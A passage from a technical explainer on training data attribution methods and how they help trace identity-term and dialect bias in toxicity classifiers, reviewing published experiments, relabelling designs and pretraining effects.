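They recommend the first layer, which stores a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. A text's gradient there is zero for every word it doesn't contain, so the score is a sum over the words that two texts share:

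score = Σ ∇ℓ(z) for word w · ∇ℓ(z′) for word w

These gradients pass back through the whole network, so they depend on context. The score for "not" was 0.34 between two sentences that used it to express dislike, but close to zero when one sentence used it in "not only" instead. The markers that a network adds at the start and end of every text also count as shared words, so two texts with no ordinary words in common can still influence each other.

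This sum also shows how much of the influence comes from each word. In one example, a training comment labelled harmless had a score of −9.2 for a toxic test comment, and the word "lazy" accounted for −7.6 of that. A developer could check in the same way whether a toxic training comment affects the prediction for "I am a gay man" through "gay" or another word. If training changed only the last layer and left the pretrained network unchanged, the argument against using that layer may not apply.

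Outliers can dominate any gradient method. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that some training examples have such large gradients that dot products overestimate their influence. Mislabelled comments often have large gradients. In language models, long texts often do too, because the program adds up the loss over every token. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients fixes this. Suppose the test text has a gradient of (1, 0), an outlier has (3, 9) and an ordinary comment containing "gay" has (0.8, 0.2). The outlier has the higher dot product, 3 to 0.8, but after the division the ordinary comment scores higher, 0.97 to 0.32.

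Division isn't always the right choice, because the outlier may have moved the prediction further. The adjusted score ranks examples by their effect on this prediction relative to their overall effect on the model. That suits a search for comments related to "gay", but in a search for wrong labels it could hide the examples the developer wants to find. Garima and colleagues kept the plain product and removed misclassified training examples from the list instead.

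TracIn needs checkpoints, so a developer should save them during training. The most useful ones are from when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss jumps around at the very start and the gradients are tiny once training has converged. Han and Tsvetkov used three checkpoints, one after each pass through the data. A program can then compress and store each training example's gradient once and reuse it for every later complaint. If each compressed gradient has 65,536 numbers, as in TrackStar, and each number takes two bytes, the gradients for all 159,686 Wikipedia comments would take up about 21 gigabytes. Those for the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take up about 48 terabytes.

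Influence functions based on LiSSA take additional computing time for each new test text. Han and Tsvetkov report 15 minutes on one graphics card for each pair of a training example and a probe. They must mean 15 minutes per probe, since 12,000 training examples and 100 probes would otherwise take 34 years. At that rate, 100 probes would take 25 hours. Training their classifier took ten minutes, so in those 25 hours a developer who already suspected particular groups of comments could have retrained it 150 times, leaving out a different group each time.

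## How well these methods find the real source

An attribution method always produces a ranked list of training examples, even if the ones at the top had nothing to do with the error. Researchers check these lists by deleting the top examples and retraining, or by testing whether the scores identify the source of a cue when that source is already known. Most of the tests on text classifiers date from 2020 to 2022 and used BERT. The larger tests from 2026 used language models that generate text.

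### Deleting the top examples

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov fine-tuned one BERT network on 10,000 sentences from film reviews and another on 10,000 sentence pairs, to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. They ranked the training examples by influence on each test prediction, deleted 1,000 of them and retrained, repeating this with five random starts.

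Deleting the 1,000 training examples scored as most supportive of a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 6.0 percentage points for sentiment and 11.6 for inference. Deleting 1,000 at random lowered it by 1.7 points for sentiment and barely changed it for inference, so the scores did identify examples that mattered. They were less useful for finding examples that worked against a prediction, since deleting those raised confidence by only 0.2 points for sentiment and 2.0 for inference.

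Random deletion is an easy baseline to beat. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) compared influence functions with much simpler methods, including finding the training texts whose internal representations are closest to the test text's. For each of 50 test texts, they deleted the 50 or 500 training examples each method ranked highest and retrained BERT. They also took 1,000 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words and examined the cases where the model wrongly predicted that one sentence follows from the other, presumably because of the shared words. If a method works, the training pairs it ranks highest for these errors should also share many words.

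| Method | Fall in points, inference, 50 deleted | Inference, 500 deleted | Sentiment, 500 deleted | Word overlap in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| Nearest neighbours (distance) | 10.2 | 26.6 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 8.8 | 30.6 | 43.0 | 0.56 |
| Influence function | 4.2 | 40.7 | 52.6 | 0.44 |
| Influence function, lengths divided out | 6.8 | 34.7 | 53.7 | 0.56 |
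| Gradient product | 2.2 | 44.6 | 51.6 | 0.44 |
| Gradient product, lengths divided out | 3.0 | 27.9 | 52.8 | 0.56 |

No method did best in every test. On the inference task with 50 deletions, the plain influence function did no better than chance, and nearest neighbours did more than twice as well. With 500 deletions, the plain influence function did better than nearest neighbours. The plain influence function and gradient product also hardly favoured pairs with shared words, probably because they ranked the same hard-to-fit examples highest whatever the test text. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients fixed this.

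The falls are also much larger than those Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov measured after deleting twice as many examples. The size of the effect evidently depends on the setup, so only comparisons within one experiment are informative. Part of the fall may also come from removing hundreds of similar texts with the same label, which would weaken a prediction even if the method had found nothing specific. Deleting random examples with the predicted label would be a fairer control.

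Scoring the training set for one test sentence took about five minutes with an influence function over BERT's top five layers, under 0.01 seconds with only the last layer, and under 0.0001 seconds with nearest neighbours. Scoring it for all 1,821 test sentences would take about six days with the five-layer method and 0.2 seconds with nearest neighbours. The rankings from five layers and from one were highly correlated, so the extra layers made little difference in this test.

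### From influential examples to the cue

Reading influential examples can suggest a cue that the model didn't use. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov found that when the two sentences in a test pair shared many words, the most influential training pairs tended to share many words too. This tendency was just as strong when the model answered "doesn't follow" as when it answered "follows", the answer that word overlap would suggest. They conclude that a cue's presence in the top examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model exploited it. The same pattern would appear if the influence scores favoured training texts that look like the test text.

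In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour and three co-authors used a cue that was easier to check. Some IMDB film reviews contain a numerical rating such as "8/10", and a sentiment classifier can rely on the number instead of the text. The researchers trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. When they replaced each rating with an extreme one that contradicted the review, 38% of the predictions flipped, so the model relied on the numbers. They then checked how often a number appeared among the top five words that each method produced for a test review.

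Example scores alone never found a number. Integrated gradients, which highlights words in the test review, found one for 78% of reviews. Combining the two kinds of method worked best. The combined method finds the influential training reviews, then highlights the words that made them influential. One version found a number in 98% of cases. Another, which trained a small model to distinguish the words of influential reviews from those of uninfluential ones, found one in 99%.

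The 0% is partly due to how the researchers counted. To get words from the example scores, they gave every word in an influential review the same importance, so common words were bound to fill the top five. A person reading those reviews might well have noticed the ratings. The combinations ranged from 48% to 99%, and some did no better than highlighting alone. A developer who doesn't know the cue can't tell in advance which combination will work.

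Reading the examples failed on a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, because the researchers saw nothing unusual in the influential tweets behind the classifier's errors. The combined method then listed "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking "white" flipped 33% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and masking "!" flipped 8%, compared with 2% for a random word. This confirms that the model relied on both, but some of the flips may be legitimate, because "white trash" is an insult and masking half of it can change the correct label.

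Reading the influential examples worked better on a set of yes-or-no questions. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", those examples tended to be worded the same way. When the researchers rephrased such questions as "Is X different from Y?", which reverses the correct answer, only 23% of the model's answers changed.

Training examples can also reveal a cue that is missing from the misclassified input. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a patch to training pictures of sheep, and the model then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Highlighting parts of the misclassified picture could not reveal the missing patch, but the most influential training pictures were sheep with the patch. Similarly, if most harmless comments in a text classifier's training data contained a greeting, the classifier might flag harmless comments without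 one.

### Can people name the cue?

The 2022 paper also includes a study with nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing. The researchers planted cues in film reviews so that certain neutral adjectives, first names or pronouns were tied to a label in the training data but not in the test data. Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of cue and a different kind of help. In each task, they saw ten reviews the model had misclassified and could test the model on their own texts.

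| Help | Named the planted cue | Texts tried on the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who had only the influential reviews gave up early. With nine participants, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be chance, but the gap between either of these and 3.7% is less likely to be. The students knew that there was a cue and that it consisted of specific words, but even with the best help they missed it more than half the time. A developer who reads a ranked list without knowing what to look for will probably do worse, so it makes sense to count words in the top examples as well as read them.

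### Removing a property and looking for it

In the tests on BERT, researchers knew which cue the model used, but they seldom confirmed which training texts had taught it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, established this by retraining. They worked with small language models of the GPT-2 type, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, in three steps:

1. Split the training text into sentences with a certain property and all the others.
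2. Train one model on everything and another without the sentences that have the property. Keep only the test cases that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong.
3. For each remaining case, rank a sample of about five million training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten have the property.

Four of the properties were points of grammar, which the researchers tested with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. The others were facts, such as the capital of Poland. The researchers ranked training sentences by subtracting their influence on the incorrect version from their influence on the correct one, much as "tall" was subtracted from "gay" earlier. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the best of three attribution methods and for BM25, the word-search formula.

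| Property | Correct / incorrect version | Best attribution method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Worse |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
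| Facts, general text | – | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 26% | Worse |

Reflexive pronouns are an easy case for word search. The two versions differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting their scores leaves a search for "himself", and sentences with "himself" have the property almost by definition. The same applies to "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man". If the cue is an identity term, a developer can find every training comment that contains it without calculating gradients. Attribution is more useful when the cue is not a word or phrase that a developer can search for.

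K-FAC, the method that builds two small tables for each layer, did best on all four points of grammar. TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest of the three throughout. Ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexives and words that need a negation, which required subtracting the other sentence in the pair. This is a good reason to trace the difference between two sentences when a suitable pair exists.

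Sentences without the property were often relevant too. One that supported "the boy hurt himself" might resemble "the boy hurt his knee", which also links a boy to a male pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues cite concurrent work by Dai and colleagues, who found that deleting influential sentences outside the grammatical filter lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones. A precision of 30% therefore understates how many of the sentences helped the model. Similarly, a developer who deletes every comment with a suspect word may leave part of the skew in place.

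The lists for facts were less impressive. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22%, including some sentences already counted in those two groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing by gradient length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. In toxicity data, the same adjustment could fill the top of a list with two-word insults.

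The facts also made a less reliable test. Of 601 facts with enough support in the general text, the full model knew about 113. A second model, trained without the supporting sentences, lost 52 of those, but the overall accuracies imply that it also gained about 30 that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues think that removing some names helped by eliminating wrong answers. Chance differences between the two training runs could also have contributed, in which case some of the 52 losses were unrelated to the removed sentences.

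They trained only one model for each amount of text and each version of the data, and their filters missed some sentences. Their models also predict the next word rather than classify texts. A fine-tuned classifier has far fewer training examples and only a few labels, which may make its sources easier to find, but nobody has run this test on a classifier at a similar scale.

### Why a score can differ from retraining

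The derivation of the influence function assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured what happens when this is false. They split the difference between the formula's estimate and actual retraining into five parts:

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained model. A neural network has many good solutions, and a new start can lead to a different one.
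- Damping, the constant added to make the calculation possible, acts as a penalty on moving far from the trained parameters.
- Developers often stop training early. Continuing without one example then also changes the model simply because it trains for longer.
- The formula extrapolates along a straight line, but the real response curves.
- Programs such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse Hessian.

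The first three caused most of the mismatch on every task. In a small language model, stopping training early caused the largest part. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more examples. This error made the sum of the individual estimates too small for the 498 toxic comments containing "gay".

They argue that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. Suppose we keep the trained model, raise its loss on one example, and otherwise hold its predictions and parameters as close as possible to what they were. The new parameters minimise:

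average mismatch with the old predictions − (1/N) × loss on the removed example + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

N is the number of training examples, θˢ are the trained parameters and λ is the damping constant. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with the change in test loss for networks that recognise handwritten digits, under three definitions of "removing an example".

| Network | Retrain from the original start | Continue from the trained model | Minimise the formula above |
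|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only 20 deleted examples, so a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship. Most values in the first two columns fall in that range, but those in the last column fall outside it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same target for large language models, and *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the approximation they use to estimate it.

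This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help every user. The revised question is enough for someone looking for mislabelled comments, since an example that strongly affects the trained model is worth reading either way. Anyone who plans to delete comments and train a new classifier needs an answer to the original question, and the estimates were close to useless for answering it for single examples.

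Methods that follow the training steps, such as TracIn, don't need to assume that training reached a minimum, but they have errors of their own. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a method related to TracIn that also tracks how later steps amplify or cancel the effect of an earlier one. To measure an example's true effect, they replayed a recorded training run with that example left out of one step, which removes nearly all the randomness.

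The largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer. These methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from earlier steps. Correcting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00005. For Llama 3.2-1B, a more recent language model, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Larger steps make the straight-line approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run, so scores are least reliable for examples the model saw early. TracIn also assumes plain gradient descent, although Deng and colleagues did not measure its errors directly.

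### Chance differences between training runs

Two classifiers trained on identical data differ because of their random starting parameters and the order of the examples. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that influence scores were very sensitive to both, and to the number of examples processed at once. According to *Make Every Example Count* (2023), the top tenths of two influence-function rankings in that study overlapped by about 33% at best, compared with 10% by chance, and the rank correlation over all examples was below 0.07. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changed.

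*Make Every Example Count* found, for two methods, that scores for an example's influence on its own prediction are much more stable than scores for its influence on other predictions. These scores tend to pick out mislabelled or unusual texts, so chance is less of a problem for a developer searching for labelling mistakes than for one tracing a particular prediction.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reply that the comparison with a single retrained model is unfair. They argue that a training set determines a distribution of possible models, from which each training run draws one, and that a good score should predict how removing an example shifts that distribution. They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy", because the effect of one example is real but tiny compared with the variation between runs. A low correlation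 with one retrained model is therefore weak evidence against a score.

The toy example gives an idea of how noisy. Removing one toxic comment containing "gay" lowered the predicted toxicity by 0.049 percentage points. Suppose that a real network's prediction shifts by the same amount, but also varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points. The number of runs needed with the comment, and again without it, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

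n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.049² ≈ 26,000

About ten runs on each side of the comparison are enough to verify the effect of 50 toxic comments, which lowered the prediction by 2.6 points. Developers can feasibly check a group of comments this way, but no developer will verify the score of a single comment.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that a training example can affect how much predictions vary between training runs, as well as their average. In a small regression task, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more. A text classifier could be unstable in the same way on a rare identity term, flagging harmless comments that contain it after one training run and passing them after another. The experiments used small networks on numbers and images, so it is still unknown how well the estimates work for text classifiers.

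### Averages and disagreements

The results of Sindlinger and colleagues fit this defence fairly well. Averaged over many test cases, sentences with the property had more influence than other sentences for most combinations of property, method and amount of training text, even where few of them reached the top ten for a given case. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) tests an even larger unit, dividing the training of an image classifier and a toxicity classifier into ten stages each. Its estimates of the effect of skipping particular stages correlated highly with the results of actual retraining. However, each stage of the toxicity classifier's training contains thousands of comments, so the developer still has to find out what was in them.

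A skew against an identity term usually comes from many comments, so averaging their influence helps. A developer can calculate the average influence of all toxic comments containing "gay" over several hundred wrongly flagged texts and several training runs, then compare it with the average for other toxic comments of similar length. This requires the developer to already suspect a particular group of comments. Without a suspicion to test, the developer has to rely on the comments ranked most influential, and chance affects which comments those are.

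Averaging also can't settle which method to believe. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five text-generation tasks. Methods from different families (gradients, internal states, text embeddings and shared words) ranked the training documents very differently. BM25 often matched documents because they had the same prompt template, while gradients and embeddings tended to group documents by structure or type of answer. The study measured how much the methods agree, not how accurate they are, so it doesn't show which family is right. Schoenegger and Roth also acknowledge that simple classification may give different results.

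The study argues that methods can disagree about the full ranking and still agree about which of two documents matters more. This is hard to accept as stated, because pairwise agreement determines Kendall's τ, a standard measure of rank correlation. If two methods agree on 75% of random pairs, their τ is 2 × 0.75 − 1, or 0.5. The two results can differ in this study because the test fits a separate model for each prediction, and that model may reverse a method's order. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would therefore count as perfectly predictable from each other. A reversed ranking is a serious fault when tracing a bias, because it confuses the comments that caused an error with those that worked against it.

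### Testing a method on a planted cue

A developer can find out how a method performs on their own classifier by planting a cue and trying to trace it. To imitate the skew in the Wikipedia data, they could pick a neutral adjective that is about equally common in toxic and harmless comments and insert it into 498 toxic and 370 harmless ones. After training a copy of the classifier on the altered comments, they add the adjective to harmless comments that the model hasn't seen. If the toxicity scores don't rise, the model didn't learn the cue, so there is nothing to trace.

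If the scores rise, the developer runs the attribution method on the comments that the copy now wrongly flags, and counts how many of the top 100 training examples are among the 498 planted comments. A random list of 100 would contain about 0.3 of them on average. BM25 is harder to beat, because searching for the adjective and keeping only comments labeled toxic would find all 498, mixed only with toxic comments that already contained the adjective.

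*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes ways to vary the cue. A setting p controls how often the inserted token matches the label:

p = P(token indicates label y | label is y)

In the test data, p is zero, so the token always points to the wrong label and a model that relies on it does as badly as possible. A developer can find the weakest cue the method can still trace by lowering p in the training data from 1 towards chance. In another design, a hidden factor influences both the token and the recorded label, as might happen if one careless rater labelled all the comments from one forum.

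The same paper also creates a skew purely by leaving texts out, which is closer to what happened with "gay", where harmless comments were missing. For example, a developer could delete harmless comments of 40 to 50 words until 57% of the comments of that length are toxic. A word search can't find this cue, so this skew is a better test of whether attribution is worth the effort. Even a perfect method can return only the toxic comments that remain, because a text that isn't in the training set has no score.

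Two more checks need no planted cue. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared each method's rankings on trained and untrained networks, since a ranking that stays the same can't reflect anything the model learned from the labels. Nearest neighbours passed easily, with correlations of at most 0.06, while the plain influence function had a correlation of −0.30 on sentiment. The other check is to train the classifier three or four times with different random starts and compare the top 100 examples for the same error. Two random lists of 100 from the Wikipedia data would share 0.06 comments on average, so sharing even a dozen would be far above chance, but the other 88 would still depend on which run the developer used.

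## When the labels or the pretrained model are the source

Word counts and attribution scores can identify a group of comments without showing why those comments are labeled toxic. The dataset may include too many abusive comments of that kind, or the raters may have marked harmless ones as abusive. Adding harmless comments would fix the first problem, and relabeling would fix the second. Google's audit of the Wikipedia data found that the labels were correct, so the problem was the choice of comments. There is evidence of both problems for African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them.

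### Relabelling a sample

To tell the two apart, a developer can ask new raters to label a sample without seeing the old labels. For the 868 comments containing "gay", the sample might include 200 that the first raters called toxic and 200 that they called harmless, mixed with comments without the word so that nobody guesses the purpose. The answers give an estimate of the toxic share that the new raters would find among all 868:

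new toxic share = 0.574 × a + 0.426 × b

Here a is the share of the "toxic" sample that the new raters also call toxic, and b is the share of the "harmless" sample that they call toxic. If a is 95% and b is 3%, the new toxic share for comments with the word is 55.8%. The old labels then account for less than two of the 47.8 percentage points by which the original share exceeded the base rate. If a is only 60% and b is still 3%, the new share is 35.7%, so the old labels account for about 22 points and the choice of texts for the other 26. This assumes that the new raters leave the base rate at 9.6%. The developer should check that on the comments without the word, because a more lenient panel would lower the base rate as well as the new share.

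It helps to change the raters and the context separately, because if both change at once, a drop in the share of comments labeled toxic could come from either. One panel, from the same pool as the first raters, can label the comments under the original instructions to show how much the labels vary by chance. A second panel, from the group concerned, can label the same comments under the same instructions. A third, from the original pool, can also see the writer's dialect or the earlier messages in the conversation.

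Researchers can test whether the choice of texts caused the bias by having the same raters label different comments under the same instructions. If the raters find a random sample of comments in a dialect no more toxic than average, but find the training set's comments in that dialect more toxic than average, the likely cause is how the training set was collected.

### Tweets in African American English

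In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday", an inoffensive sentence in African American English (AAE), a toxicity score of 0.95, while "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06. Sap, Card and colleagues gave this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) and looked for the source of such errors in two widely used sets of labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and census data for the tweets' locations. The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in one set (0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

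Classifiers trained on the two sets made very different errors on the two dialects:

| Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First set: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second set: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second set: abusive, hateful or spam, but passed as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). It misclassified only 5.7% of the AAE tweets but wrongly flagged 46.3% of those without the "offensive" label, so at most 0.057/0.463, or about 12%, of the AAE tweets in the test data lacked that label. A classifier trained on such data has hardly any examples of inoffensive AAE, and it could learn to associate the dialect with offensiveness even if every label were right. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) makes the more general point that classifiers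 can learn bias even from perfect labels.

Sap and colleagues also tested the labels. They showed 1,351 tweets to three groups of crowd workers, with five workers per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third had to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

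| Information given | Could it offend anyone? | Does it offend you? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the decreases were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%, so the labels in these sets partly reflect what the raters didn't know about the writers. The new answers weren't clearly better, though. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced. A developer repeating the experiment could include tweets in other dialects to check whether instructions to think about the author make people more lenient towards everyone. About 70% of the "yes" answers to the first question remained when workers considered race, so missing context probably explains only part of the skew.

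Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the skew in five sets of tweets, including the two above. They trained a classifier on each set, using only counts of words and short phrases. They then ran all five classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in language associated with Black Americans and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in language associated with white Americans. One classifier labeled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second's. The classifiers used no pretrained word vectors, so pretraining can't have caused the skew.

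Part of the gap comes from individual words. A reclaimed form of the n-word was 15 times as common in the first group of tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing that word, most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. But among tweets containing a common sexist slur, one classifier still predicted hate speech for 7.4% of the first group and 2.7% of the second. The researchers had no correct labels for these tweets, so they could not rule out real differences in abuse between the two groups.

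The datasets may be skewed because researchers often found tweets by searching for words from a crowdsourced list of hate terms. Some of those words are common in African American English (AAE), so the searches returned too many AAE tweets. The raters may have added to the problem. In one dataset, 48% of them were in Venezuela, and nobody had checked how well they understood English slang. Using expert raters might not fix this, since a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists still called AAE tweets sexist almost twice as often as other tweets.

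These classifiers are now outdated, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026) still cites both studies as evidence that moderation penalises the dialect.

### Whose labels?

Having people from the group concerned do the relabelling may change the labels less than one would expect. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate five posts in AAE, five that were hostile to Black people and five that contained only swearing. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. With about 83 Black raters, though, the study could have missed a modest difference.

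People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call the hostile posts racist, with a correlation of −0.57, or about a third of the variation in ratings. For the AAE posts, the correlation was +0.09, or less than 1% of the variation. A second study, in which six people rated each of 571 posts, found that conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. A developer worried about missed racism should therefore pay close attention to raters' attitudes. Telling raters about the dialect had a clearer effect on false positives for AAE than any difference between raters in this study.

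Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group often use as a sign of friendship or pride, are harder still. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April, recruited 21 people who belonged to the groups concerned. Each labelled 100 posts containing one of three slurs. They decided whether the slur was derogatory, and whether a moderation system should report the post if its author belonged to the group and if the author did not. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of raters:

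α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

| Slur against | Raters | Derogatory? | Report an insider? | Report an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA+ people | 6 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Women | 9 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Black people | 6 | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

An alpha of 0.80 counts as high, so agreement was poor throughout. The value of −0.06 may exaggerate the disagreement. If each rater independently wanted to report 95% of the posts, any two would agree on about 90% of them, yet alpha would be near zero because chance alone would produce that much agreement. The raters came from networks for AI researchers and had no training for the task, so the exact values may not apply to other people. In interviews, they attributed their differences to personal history. One trans interviewee thought of the slur against gay people as a word for cisgender gay men to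 reclaim, so the raters disagreed even about who belonged to the group.

Chance and colleagues also compared the share of raters who wanted to report each post with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the slur against Black people, the average difference was 0.14 when raters imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined an insider. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if outsiders had written them. It receives only the text, so it cannot tell insiders from outsiders.

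### Disagreement and label errors

Suppose 40% of a community would want a certain post reported. A panel of five members drawn at random will have a majority for reporting it 32% of the time, and two such panels will reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time. Relabelling a thousand posts like this would change hundreds of labels without correcting any, because the community is divided on each post and neither yes nor no is the true label. A developer can train on the share of people who want a post reported, or decide whose judgement the classifier should follow and report its errors against each group's labels separately. Chance and colleagues conclude that labels from group members do not by themselves make a reliable standard.

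Automatic searches for wrong labels usually don't account for this. A typical search trains a classifier on part of the data, scores the rest, and lists the comments whose recorded label the classifier rates least likely. This works well for careless mistakes, which don't fit the pattern in the other labels, but it can also list comments whose labels reflect a minority view, for the same reason.

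The toy classifier scores every comment with "gay" at 0.574 and all others at 0.094, so a harmless comment with the word has a loss of −ln(0.426), or 0.85, while any other harmless comment has a loss of 0.10. If a developer ranks the comments labeled harmless by loss to find abuse that raters missed, all 370 with "gay" will be at the top of the list. Deleting or relabeling them would leave a training set in which every comment with the word is labeled toxic.

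The same thing can happen when a few raters who know a dialect disagree with the majority. If nine in ten labels on a reclaimed expression are "toxic", a classifier that has learned this rate gives the minority's labels a loss of 2.30 and the majority's 0.11. The search will then list the better-informed raters' labels as suspected errors. Before changing anything, a developer should check whether the suspected errors cluster around one identity term, dialect or rater. If they do, new raters should label those comments blind, along with comments from the same group that the search did not list.

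### Crossing base models with training sets

Relabelling will not remove an association that the model learned in pretraining. To test for one, a developer can train classifiers on all four combinations of two base models and two fine-tuning sets. A skew that comes from the labelled texts should change with the fine-tuning set, while one that comes from pretraining should change with the base model. Each combination needs several training runs to average out random variation.

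Das and colleagues' 2025 study of Bengali used this design on a larger scale, with 19 fine-tuning sets and two base models. UNMASK made half of the comparison, finding that BERT and RoBERTa relied on different patterns after training on the same data. For toxicity, the most useful example is *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) because it used the Wikipedia comments. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained RoBERTa and a copy with random starting weights, then repeated this after deleting every comment that contained any of 50 identity terms.

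For each version, they measured the difference between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The table shows the correlation, across terms, between these differences and those of the ordinary classifier.

| Starting point | All comments | No comments with identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Either source was enough to produce much of the pattern. Deleting only the comments gave a correlation of 0.93, which could lead a developer to conclude that the fine-tuning data hardly mattered. Removing only the pretraining gave 0.64, and a developer who saw that result would blame mostly the fine-tuning data. The pattern disappeared only when both were removed. The pretrained classifier flagged the one-word text "gay" even when its fine-tuning data never contained the word.

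The bottom row is less certain than the top one. Without pretraining, the classifiers labelled 67% of comments correctly on average, whereas labelling every comment harmless would be correct about 90% of the time. Their poor accuracy may explain some of the lost correlation. Correlation also measures only the order and relative spacing of the terms, so it would stay at 0.93 if every skew shrank by half.

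Steed and colleagues put more weight on the fine-tuning data than on the pretrained model. They measured the pretrained model's bias by having it complete sentences such as "my gay sibling is ..." and scoring the sentiment of the words it chose. A large rise in negative sentiment (one standard deviation) was associated with a 3.7% rise in a term's false positive rate, and a 10% rise in the share of the term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% rise. It is not clear that the change in sentiment and the change in toxic share are the same size, so comparing their effects is a weak basis for ranking the two sources. Stronger evidence is that removing bias from the pretrained model's word representations before fine-tuning left the classifiers' errors almost unchanged, at least in their second task, sorting biographies by occupation.

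Dixon and colleagues succeeded by adding texts, but deleting comments failed. This may be because harmless examples of "gay" counteract an association the model learned in pretraining, while a training set without the word leaves that association unchanged.

### Measuring the base model alone

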